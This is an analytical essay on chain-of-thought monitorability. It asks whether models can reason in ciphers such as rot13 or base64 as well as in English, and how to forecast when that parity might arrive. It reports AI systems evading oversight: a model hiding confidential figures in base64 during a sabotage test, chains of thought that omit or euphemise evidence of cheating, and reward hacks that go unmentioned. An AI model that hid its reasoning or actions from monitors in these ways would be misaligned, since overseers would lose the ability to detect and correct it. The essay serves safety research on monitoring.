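Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Outsiders could therefore run the same tests on a model that reasons in rot13. The drop in g-mean² compared with plain-text reasoning would directly measure how much harder the encoding makes monitoring.

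### Smaller models that reason for longer

Guan and colleagues also trained a series of models across a hundredfold range of training compute, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before answering, and compared monitorability at equal capability.

A small model that reasons for a long time can roughly match a large one that reasons briefly, and it proved easier to monitor. However, it uses more computation overall and is slightly less capable, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". The larger model may be harder to monitor because it does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can stay in its activations.

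The result is less firm than the comparison of monitors. Guan and colleagues trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was far from the trend. They measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, and they didn't count the longer wait for an answer.

If larger models are also better at ciphers, as the evidence suggests, a developer who chose the smaller model would get longer chains of reasoning that the model is less able to encipher. But the extra length helps a monitor only if the monitor can read the text.

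### Who can read the text

How much parity would matter for monitoring depends on who, or what, can make sense of the encoding:

| Encoded text | Example | What parity would change |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can read it | French, or rot13 for a strong monitor | Little, apart from reading errors |
| A program can decode it | Base64 | Little, if the developer runs the program |
| Nobody can decode it, but it looks odd | A private shorthand | A lot, since using it would no longer cost accuracy |
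| It looks like ordinary English | A hidden message | Little, since this takes a different skill |

Even when a monitor can read an encoding, it may not read it reliably. Suppose it understands a share q of the encoded chains and has to rely on actions for the rest. If C is its detection rate with a readable chain and A its rate from actions alone, it catches

D = q·C + (1 − q)·A

With C at 90% and A at 50%, a monitor that understands 95% of the chains catches 88% of misbehaviour. One that understands half catches 70%, and one that understands none catches 50%. A model's move from English to rot13 could therefore lower the catch rate by 2 points or by 40, even if the model reasons equally well in rot13 in both cases, so a forecast of parity is of little use for safety without a forecast of q.

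The monitor has some advantages. Most models decoded base64 better than they encoded it. A monitor can also decode the text step by step in plain English, as o3-mini did with shift ciphers, while the model it watches has to reason in the cipher. It can reason for longer, too. OpenAI found that longer reasoning improved monitors, and improved them faster when they could see the chain of thought.

Developers may want to use a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one they don't. If the stronger model can reason as well in an encoding as in plain text a year before the monitor can read that encoding, the developer can't use the monitor to check that reasoning for a year. Safety filters could cause the same problem, as they did for three Claude models in *Base64Bench*, if they make the monitor refuse to read the encoded text.

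When a program can decode the text, the monitor's own decoding skill hardly matters. A computer can decode rot13 or base64 almost instantly, so the difficulty is recognising the encoding and handling errors. If a model drops one base64 character, software can try each of the four possible groupings and keep the one that gives readable text. Base64 is also conspicuous. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, GPT-6 Astra usually put confidential figures into a web page in base64 or a similar code. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught this more often than it caught the subtler attempts of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test involved encoded output rather than encoded reasoning, but a page of base64 in a chain of thought would be at least as easy to spot.

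A private shorthand that nobody can decode is more serious for monitoring than a known cipher such as rot13. A model that switched to a private shorthand today would probably solve fewer problems, so training for correct answers should discourage it. That pressure would disappear if the model could reason as well in the shorthand as in plain text. However, a model's ability to reason that well in rot13 is only loosely related to its ability to do so in a private shorthand, since rot13 appears in the training data and has a fixed rule.

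Encoded reasoning that looks odd still gives a developer a warning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose having a language model, calibrated against human ratings, rate the legibility of reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They say Google DeepMind already reports such a measure. People can investigate a chain of thought that scores 0 if only one in ten thousand does. If half do, the developer learns only that it can no longer rely on the chain of thought and must monitor the model's actions instead.

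Reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking English gives no such warning, but skill in rot13 is poor evidence that a model can hide reasoning this way, because rot13 needs no cover text. OpenAI's tests found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning like this when a problem requires written reasoning.

### Can models control how they reason?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability matters for encoded reasoning because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase when told to is unlikely to keep it in rot13. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this ability called CoT-Control.

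The test has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge, coding or tool use with one instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning chains in which the model follows the instruction.

The leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had understood the instructions, since they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores slightly. An automatic search for better prompts also raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

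In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the benefit tapered off. Longer reasoning reduced control, and so did reinforcement learning in the one training run OpenAI followed, where a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by more than a factor of ten as it learned mathematics. OpenAI took the low scores as good news for monitoring, but warned that it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low.

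They did not stay low for long. Astra's system card gives scores for chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, because short chains are easier to control:

| Model | Chains that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures come only from the question-answering tasks and from chains of one length, so they aren't directly comparable with the March range. But the increase appeared on all three question sets and all eight types of instruction.

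One of the published examples is close to encoded reasoning. OpenAI gave the three models a physics question about decaying particles and told them to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to follow the instruction, then didn't follow it. Sol wrote mostly in symbols and also failed to comply. Astra alternated letters from the first word and throughout the calculation, which must break most words into unfamiliar tokens. All three models got the right answer, so the example doesn't show that Astra needed the written steps.

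Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened to the small model in March. The November study by Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control. These results are compatible if the effect depends on the model and what the training rewards. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics gives it little reward for following unusual instructions.

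OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause the increase in control. It found that control rose together with the ability to answer without written steps, possibly because a model that relies less on its chain to solve the problem has more capacity left to follow the instruction. If so, high control scores could coexist with poor encoded reasoning, because a model might write flawless rot13 that contributes nothing to its answer. CoT-Control measures whether the model follows the instruction, so it can't distinguish such text from encoded reasoning that improves the answer, but normalised uplift can.

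The trend at other companies is less clear. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview, using the prompt that worked best. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal chain length. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, more than any model current in October. Nobody had noticed because CoT-Control didn't exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released. A jump in one company's scores may therefore partly reflect that company catching up with another.

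凤凰网科技 reports that in the UK institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. High reasoning effort may therefore help monitoring by giving the monitor more evidence and making the text harder for the model to control.

### Does unreadable reasoning appear unprompted?

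All of these tests measure what models do when instructed, so they are weak evidence of what models do by default. There are some signs of drift from standard English. Davies and Bearman cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which leading reasoning models departed from it and used words in ways that people find unnatural. When OpenAI published reasoning from AI agents involved in a case of misbehaviour, it printed plain-language interpretations beside the originals, presumably because the originals were hard to understand.

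Mixed languages are a milder form of drift. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model from early 2025 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone and mixed languages in its chains of thought. A monitor that knows the languages involved loses little from this. Reinforcement learning can also reverse this drift, as when Qwen3-4B returned to English after being rewarded only for correct answers. We would expect this if training favours the language a model reasons in best, and it suggests that parity with English would remove one of the forces that keep reasoning in English.

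It also matters whether the unreadable parts help the model reach its answer. A strange passage might contain an intermediate result in shorthand. It might act as filler, which helps the model but contains nothing to decode, or it might be a habit left over from training that has no effect on the answer.

A tester could distinguish these possibilities by editing the chain before the model answers. If deleting the passage leaves accuracy unchanged, the model didn't need it. If accuracy falls but recovers when filler of the same length replaces the passage, the benefit came from computation. If only a clear English paraphrase restores accuracy, the content mattered. The paraphrase test is impossible when nobody can translate the code, and deletion leaves the model with a broken text, as it did in the ARENA project. The evidence reviewed here includes no results from such tests on illegible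 reasoning that arose unprompted.

Guan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only whether the monitor still succeeds. If strange wording hides something the monitor needs, g-mean² should fall; otherwise it should stay about the same. This is a sensible test for overseers, but it doesn't show whether the model is reasoning in the strange text.

By that measure, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought, and generally also when the monitor sees everything, though it is easier to monitor from actions alone. Encoding doesn't seem to be the cause, since the problems described here all occurred in readable English. Most of the gap comes from shorter chains that leave out or weaken the relevant evidence, and some chains are empty or nearly so. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained in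 two others, where the experimenters' changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave plausible grounds that never mentioned those changes. Astra's wording was also sometimes euphemistic, describing a way of cheating on a coding test as ordinary code organisation.

### A minor risk or an early sign?

One argument for treating encoded reasoning as a minor risk is that a cipher uses extra tokens and usually lowers accuracy, anyone can see it, and a program can often undo it. Models can become hard to monitor much more easily, as Astra's short chains show, and a model that can simply leave something out has little need of a cipher. A Google safety report that Cheng quotes gives another example. In a small experimental run, training put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, and the share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring) that the model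 never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, its mentions of such hacks stayed roughly constant.

People who see encoded reasoning as an early sign of lost oversight worry less about rot13 itself than about the ability it requires, which is to obey a demanding rule about form while solving a problem. Scores on CoT-Control, which measures this ability, rose from 1.7% to 60.9% in about five months. In September, OpenAI wrote that if later models declined as Astra had, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Pachocki and colleagues concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

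The value of monitoring a model's output depends largely on how long models need to write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that because Astra shows no sign of hiding reasoning in ordinary text, the risk of it evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the set of such tasks is growing quickly as models get better at answering directly. The argument would also be weaker if a model could reason as well in an encoding that monitors can't decode as it does in plain text, because it could then do harder tasks without reasoning in text that a monitor can follow.

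Known ciphers probably pose only a minor risk, because developers can decode them and the observed decline has other causes. If a model could reason as well in rot13 as in plain text, that would still be worth knowing, mainly as a measure of how freely it can change the form of its reasoning while keeping it coherent.

Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested, whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor for different reasons, including compression and training against a monitor. The method doesn't need a monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

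Their reward uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a chain of thought C, an output Y and any reversible encoding f,

I(f(C); Y) = I(C; Y)

A chain of thought in rot13 is exactly as informative about the output as the same chain in English. In practice, though, a trainer who rewards mutual information between the chain and the output has to use a model to estimate it, and the estimate may favour text that the model reads well. As models come to read encoded text as well as English, that preference would presumably fade, and the reward would do less to keep reasoning in English. Adding a legibility score to the reward could fix this, but it might teach the model to write whatever the grader finds easy to read.

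Outsiders would also need access to the reasoning to see any of this. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose with five indicators they consider important, including legibility and how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. Disclosure may not be enough, since OpenAI published Astra's decline and released the model anyway.

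## How can one forecast when encoded reasoning reaches parity?

One can forecast parity in five steps: defining parity as a testable event, choosing what to plot scores against, fitting a curve, checking the method on held-out results, and giving the answer as a range. The score to plot is normalised uplift, U, the share of the gain from plain-text reasoning that encoded reasoning keeps. The evidence reviewed here doesn't include U values for one cipher across several model sizes, so the worked example below uses invented numbers.

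### Defining the event

A testable forecast might be that, before 1 January 2030, at least one publicly available model will reach a U of 0.95 in rot13 on 2,000 newly generated arithmetic problems where plain-text reasoning adds at least 40 points. The model would get ten worked examples in the prompt and no special training. A claim that models will soon reason as well in encoded text as in English is too vague to test.

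Every part of that statement affects the date. Using Base64 instead of rot13, or competition mathematics instead of arithmetic, would probably make the date later. Letting the tester train the model first would probably make it earlier. The statement should also specify whether the measured U or its whole confidence interval has to reach 0.95, since a model whose true U is exactly 0.95 would score below that in about half of all tests.

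*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public record on 62 AI systems and treats a benchmark score as a joint product of the model, the test version, the prompt, the computing budget and the grader. A change in any of the last four can change the score even if the model's ability stays the same. A forecaster therefore has to record these four at the start and keep them fixed throughout the series.

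### Choosing the horizontal axis

The candidate predictors are parameter count, training compute, perplexity and release date. Parameter count and compute work well for a series of models that one team trained on the same data, but they are mostly unavailable for commercial models. Costa found no estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR.

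One good reason to forecast with perplexity is a finding, cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer, provided that they trained on the same data. That condition no longer holds if a developer adds rot13 to the training data. The choice of text for measuring perplexity also matters. In a 2025 example, Lourie and colleagues compared two training sets on a question-answering test, and which set looked better depended on whether they measured perplexity on web text or on computer code.

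Release date is the crudest axis, since a later date doesn't itself make a model better, but it is always public and reflects every kind of progress. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared release date with compute on 38 models. It predicted benchmark scores either directly or in two stages, first predicting a general measure of ability and then converting that into a score. One measure was a model's Elo rating, which is based on people choosing between two models' replies. The other was the first principal component, a weighted average of scores on other benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can.

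The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the average of other benchmarks | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Few models were the best available when they were released, so these errors are noisy. The two-stage route is also less attractive for encoded reasoning than it looks, because the base64 and cipher tests showed that skill with encodings correlates only loosely with general ability.

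A sensible compromise is to plot two series. A family of open models with the same training data, plotted against compute, would show the shape of the curve. The best commercial models, plotted against release date, would show how far along that curve the field has progressed.

### Fitting a curve: an invented example

Suppose a developer trains two models the same way, except that the second uses ten times the compute, and U in rot13 rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Let x be the number of tenfold increases in compute since the first model.

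A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at 1. It makes the logarithm of the odds, U/(1 − U), a straight line:

ln(U/(1 − U)) = a + b·x

At x = 0, a = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386. At x = 1, a + b = ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.619, so b = 0.767. A U of 0.95 corresponds to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and therefore

x = (2.944 + 1.386)/0.767 ≈ 5.6

The alternative is a power law for the remaining gap, 1 − U, like the ones that describe loss. The gap falls from 0.80 to 0.65, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.65/0.80 = 0.8125:

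1 − U = 0.80 × 0.8125^x

Setting the gap to 0.05 gives

x = ln(0.05/0.80)/ln(0.8125) ≈ 13.4

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use a third form for benchmark accuracy, a power law for −ln(accuracy). Applied to U, it gives 8.1. All three curves pass exactly through both measurements:

| Curve | U at x = 2 | U at x = 3 | Tenfold increases to reach 0.95 |
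|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.54 | 0.71 | 5.6 |
| Power law for −ln(U) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 8.1 |
| Power law for the gap | 0.47 | 0.57 | 13.4 |

The two forms disagree most near parity, where the logistic curve more than halves the remaining gap with each tenfold increase in scale, while the power law for the gap still removes only 19% of it. A third model at x = 2 would barely help to choose between them, because their predictions there differ by at most 0.07 and the standard error of U is about 0.05 with 500 questions per condition. A model at x = 3 would help much more.

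Sampling error affects the forecast as much as the choice of curve does. If the true values were 0.15 and 0.40, each one standard error from the measurement, the logistic curve would reach 0.95 after 3.5 tenfold increases. If they were 0.25 and 0.30, it would take 16. The forecast also depends on the margin, because lowering the target from 0.95 to 0.90 removes one tenfold increase on the logistic curve and more than three on the power law for the gap. All three curves assume that U can reach 1. If encoding always impairs reasoning somewhat and U levels off at 0.9, it never reaches 0.95.

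The same problem has arisen with real data. METR fitted an exponential trend to the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) refitted METR's data with other curves, including an S-shaped one, and concluded that a plateau was plausible. Both the exponential trend and a plateau were consistent with the measurements so far. The broad capability index in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* was still rising by about 14 points a year in November 2026.

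### The dispute over emergent abilities

The curves above are based on the assumption that scores rise smoothly with scale, which researchers have disputed since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic were close to zero at sizes below 13 billion parameters and jumped at that size. The list also includes multilingual chain-of-thought reasoning, which first appeared in PaLM at 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

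Early explanations of why a model fails at a task can be wrong. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later managed the task at 540 billion parameters without a significant change of architecture. A model that cannot reason in base64 today may likewise just be too small.

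Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were artifacts of the metric, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Exact-match accuracy gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so it can stay at zero and then jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. The calculation for long enciphered chains shows the same effect, with a steady fall in slips producing a sudden rise in error-free chains.

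The mirage argument does not explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with two continuous measures on a test of general knowledge. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traced part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice accuracy to the wrong answers. Accuracy depends on the probability a model assigns to the right answer relative to a few specific wrong ones, and the probabilities of those wrong answers fluctuate with scale. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the right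 answer was compared only with the wrong answers offered. A test of encoded reasoning should therefore ask for free answers, such as a number, instead of using multiple choice.

Observational scaling laws were more promising. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models instead of training a new series. It proposes that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves that one could predict from smaller models. According to Pimpale and colleagues, a single underlying ability accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Skill in rarely used encodings may well be part of the other 20%.

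### How accurate are predictions of task scores now?

Recent work is more encouraging for short extrapolations. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted a curve to the smaller training runs and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 points. It was about half a point on a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems that most resembles a test of reasoning. They also found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than the usual method of predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, because the errors of the two stages compound.

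A factor of 6.7 is less than one tenfold increase, though, and the invented example needs at least 4.6 tenfold increases after the second model. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four small sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because each sample implied a different floor for the loss. The floor for the loss corresponds to the ceiling for U, so a series of small models would be a poor guide to whether U levels off at 0.9 or at 1.

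The same experiments suggest that training a series of models to study ciphers would be affordable, if done carefully. Scaling laws appeared in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one processor. The law did not show up when only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings were tried at each size, and it was accurate only with 256. Models this small would do almost no measurable reasoning, so they could show how loss on enciphered text scales but not how U does.

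Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether a fitted curve stays valid as methods improve. Using thousands of openly available models, they fitted, for each benchmark, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. An S-curve in log-compute worked about as well as more flexible shapes. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period stayed accurate in the next, with the share of models below the curve within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, the curve kept shifting upward, so top scores at a given amount of compute rose from one period to the next. Encoded reasoning would probably behave more like mathematics than like the stable benchmarks, several of which mainly test knowledge.

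A curve fitted to one kind of model also tends to predict other kinds poorly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to predict a model's scores on 66 tasks over the rest of its training. Its average error was 2 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves used the true future loss. On model families and architectures outside the original data, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones. The network was more robust, but it requires data from the first fifth of a training run, so it can't make predictions for models whose training hasn't started.

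*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that the variation in a large model's score over its last few training checkpoints sets a lower limit on the error in predicting that score. A forecaster can measure this variation for U with little compute by testing several late checkpoints of an open model.

### Backtesting and stating a range

To backtest a method, a forecaster applies it to old data and compares its predictions with what happened next. Pimpale and colleagues divided their models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For encoded reasoning, this would mean testing older models that are still available, which is worth doing soon because companies withdraw them.

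Forecasters can also use backtests to choose between curves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares several ways of fitting METR's data by how well they predict held-out results. A fit in which every model's success falls equally steeply with task length beat METR's original on 11 of 12 measures. A forecaster with little data on each cipher could similarly try fitting one shared steepness to rot13, base64 and the rest, with a separate starting point for each.

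The backtest errors then set the width of the range. If predictions of U missed by about 0.1, as the better methods did for benchmark scores, the predicted date could be far off, because the logistic curve in the invented example takes 1.6 tenfold increases to climb from 0.85 to 0.95. A forecaster should also check whether past ranges were wide enough. Hu and colleagues found that their 80% ranges contained the true value 77.6% of the time, close to the intended rate, but these were forecasts within a single training run.

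Since no backtest covers forecasts several tenfold increases ahead, the final range has to include estimates from more than one curve. Weighting the three curves in the example equally would give a median of 8.1 tenfold increases, with the logistic curve giving the earliest estimate and the gap curve the latest. The forecaster should also assign some probability to an unexpected jump and some to a ceiling below 0.95.

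### When the trend breaks

*New architectures.* GPT-6 Astra's direct answers were years ahead of the earlier trend, so one release with a new design or recipe can make a fitted curve obsolete. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, such a break would appear as too many new models scoring above the line that only 2% should exceed. The forecaster should then refit the curve, but a few models from one company are not enough for that. Until there are more, it is better to give two forecasts, one assuming the jump was a single event and one assuming it continues. The forecaster should also plot the direct, encoded and plain-text scores separately, since a looped model could get better at rot13 while its U falls.

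*Targeted training.* Training on converted examples could move U within days, and a curve fitted to compute would not predict the change. A forecaster can either exclude targeted training from the event, as the sample statement above does, or estimate its effect separately. Suppose the trend gives a 10% chance of parity by 2030, there is a 15% chance that a developer trains a leading model heavily on the encoding by then, and such training would succeed 80% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.80), or about 21%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a modest chance of targeted training can double the forecast probability.

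Weak elicitation can understate what a model can do. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when they ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools. The best public system built on the same model got 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available. A forecast for encoded reasoning also needs two trend lines, one for a standard prompt and one for the best result anyone can obtain, because mixing them would make gains from better prompts look like gains from better models.

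*Saturated tests.* A long series of measurements will have to move to harder problems as models' direct answers improve. The tester should run the old and new problems on the same models before dropping the old ones. Costa compared results for seven systems that METR measured with both versions of its task set. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Joining the two series without adjustment would therefore show faster progress partly because the test changed. With seven systems, a tester can reliably detect a mismatch only if it is about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% mismatch would take around 31 systems.

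### From compute to dates

To turn tenfold increases into years, the forecaster needs a growth rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If compute grows by a factor g each year, n tenfold increases take

years = n/log₁₀(g)

With g = 5, log₁₀(g) is 0.70, so one tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years. If the second model in the invented example is a leading model from December 2026, the logistic curve would reach parity after about 4.6 more tenfold increases, which would take 6.6 years, until mid-2033. The power law for the gap would reach parity after about 12.4 more, in 2044.

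Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the growth rate. The table shows the wait in years, with a slower rate added:

| Curve | 6× a year | 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| Power law for −ln(U) | 9.1 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 17.8 |
| Power law for the gap | 15.9 | 17.7 | 20.5 | 31.0 |

Within Epoch AI's interval, the choice of curve matters far more than the growth rate. But the interval describes past growth, and there is reason to expect a slowdown. Part of the growth has come from longer training, with the length of the largest runs increasing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold annual growth would fall to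 about 3.6-fold.

Chip supply is a second limit. The leading companies have been able to expand their computing capacity faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. The last column is based on the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which is growing 2.5-fold a year.

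Long waits in this table are better read as signs that compute alone won't bring parity than as predicted dates. Training compute for the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Reaching parity would take another 44,000-fold increase under the logistic curve and about a two-trillion-fold increase under the power law for the gap. If the power law is right, other changes would almost certainly determine whether models reach parity before compute could grow that much. Forecasting from release date instead of compute avoids having to convert compute into dates, but it assumes that the combination of compute, methods and data keeps improving at the same pace.

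### A dated forecast from 2025

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, made one of the few forecasts with a time frame on a related question. In 2025 he gave a 70% chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would understand the topics in at least 99% of the chains of thought written by ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. He excluded models deliberately trained or prompted to be harder to understand.

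The forecast followed quick experiments in which Roger trained Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized Anthropic models on about 160 million tokens of text in very rare encodings, such as one that replaces each letter with a random name. The models remained bad at predicting the encoded text, and when they answered questions in the code, the decoded answers were mostly gibberish. The models did not have this trouble with encodings that are common online, such as base64, and had less of it when the training included translations.

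Roger concluded that reinforcement learning was unlikely to teach models a new, incomprehensible language within a few years. He reasoned that it conveys much less information than training on text, and that a model has no reason to write in a code it cannot yet read, or to learn to read a code that nobody writes. Critics replied that a model would not pick an arbitrary code but might drift gradually, through mixed languages and invented words, into one that suits it better than English. Roger found their examples moderately persuasive but still thought the drift would take a long time. He said he had not run the experiments carefully and invited others to repeat them.

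To resolve the forecast, someone would need a random sample of each model's raw chains of thought and access to the three older models. They would show each older model a chain without the question, ask what the chain was about, and compare the answer with one from people or a stronger model. A sample of 1,000 chains would support the 99% figure with 95% confidence if the older model failed on no more than four.

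Several terms would still be ambiguous. "At least 99%" could refer to all chains pooled together, in which case a few popular models would decide the result, or to each model separately. Forecasters could also disagree about whether a looped model counts as an ordinary transformer, which matters if the reports about Astra are right, and about how to score an empty chain, since some of Astra's were empty. Some models trained in 2026 will also not be public until 2027.

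The published evidence leans towards Roger's view. The monitoring problems that OpenAI described in Astra occurred in readable English, and recognising a topic is much easier than following an argument. But outsiders have seen only a small selection of chains of thought from the leading models, and companies have some reason to publish the legible ones. Even a clear success would be weak evidence about parity, because the forecast concerns what models write by default.

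### Measurements that would signal parity early

U may stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly, so a forecaster needs measures that change earlier. Loss is the most promising. On six tasks where accuracy was still close to chance, Wei and colleagues found that larger models already gave the correct answers higher probability, though this did not let them predict when accuracy would rise sharply. For encodings, the tester could convert correct worked solutions to rot13 and compare the model's loss on them with its loss on the English originals. The comparison should be per word, not per token, because the rot13 version has more tokens.

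The slip rate, which is the number of mistakes per token when the model writes known sentences in the cipher, is closer to what matters. It has to fall to about one in 10,000 for 95% of 500-token chains to be free of harmful slips if every slip does harm, or about one in 1,000 if only a tenth do. Extrapolating this rate requires no assumption about the shape of U.

Testing models on problems of increasing length would show the next stage. A model might reach a U of 0.9 on two-step problems while scoring near zero on ten-step problems. If the length at which U falls below 0.9 doubles with each generation, a forecaster can estimate when that length will cover the problems in the event. Each of these tests should also include a filler condition of equal length.

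A fall in the amount of training a model needs is another early sign. Fang and Marks used about 85,500 examples for rot13. If newer models reach the same level with 10,000 examples, and later ones with 1,000, a few examples in the prompt may soon be enough. If the transfer laws for Python carry over to ciphers, larger models should need fewer examples.

Finally, the tester should test rot12 as well as rot13. If U rises only in rot13, the result provides little evidence about other encodings. If rot12 catches up with rot13, the tester should also forecast earlier parity for the rarer encodings.
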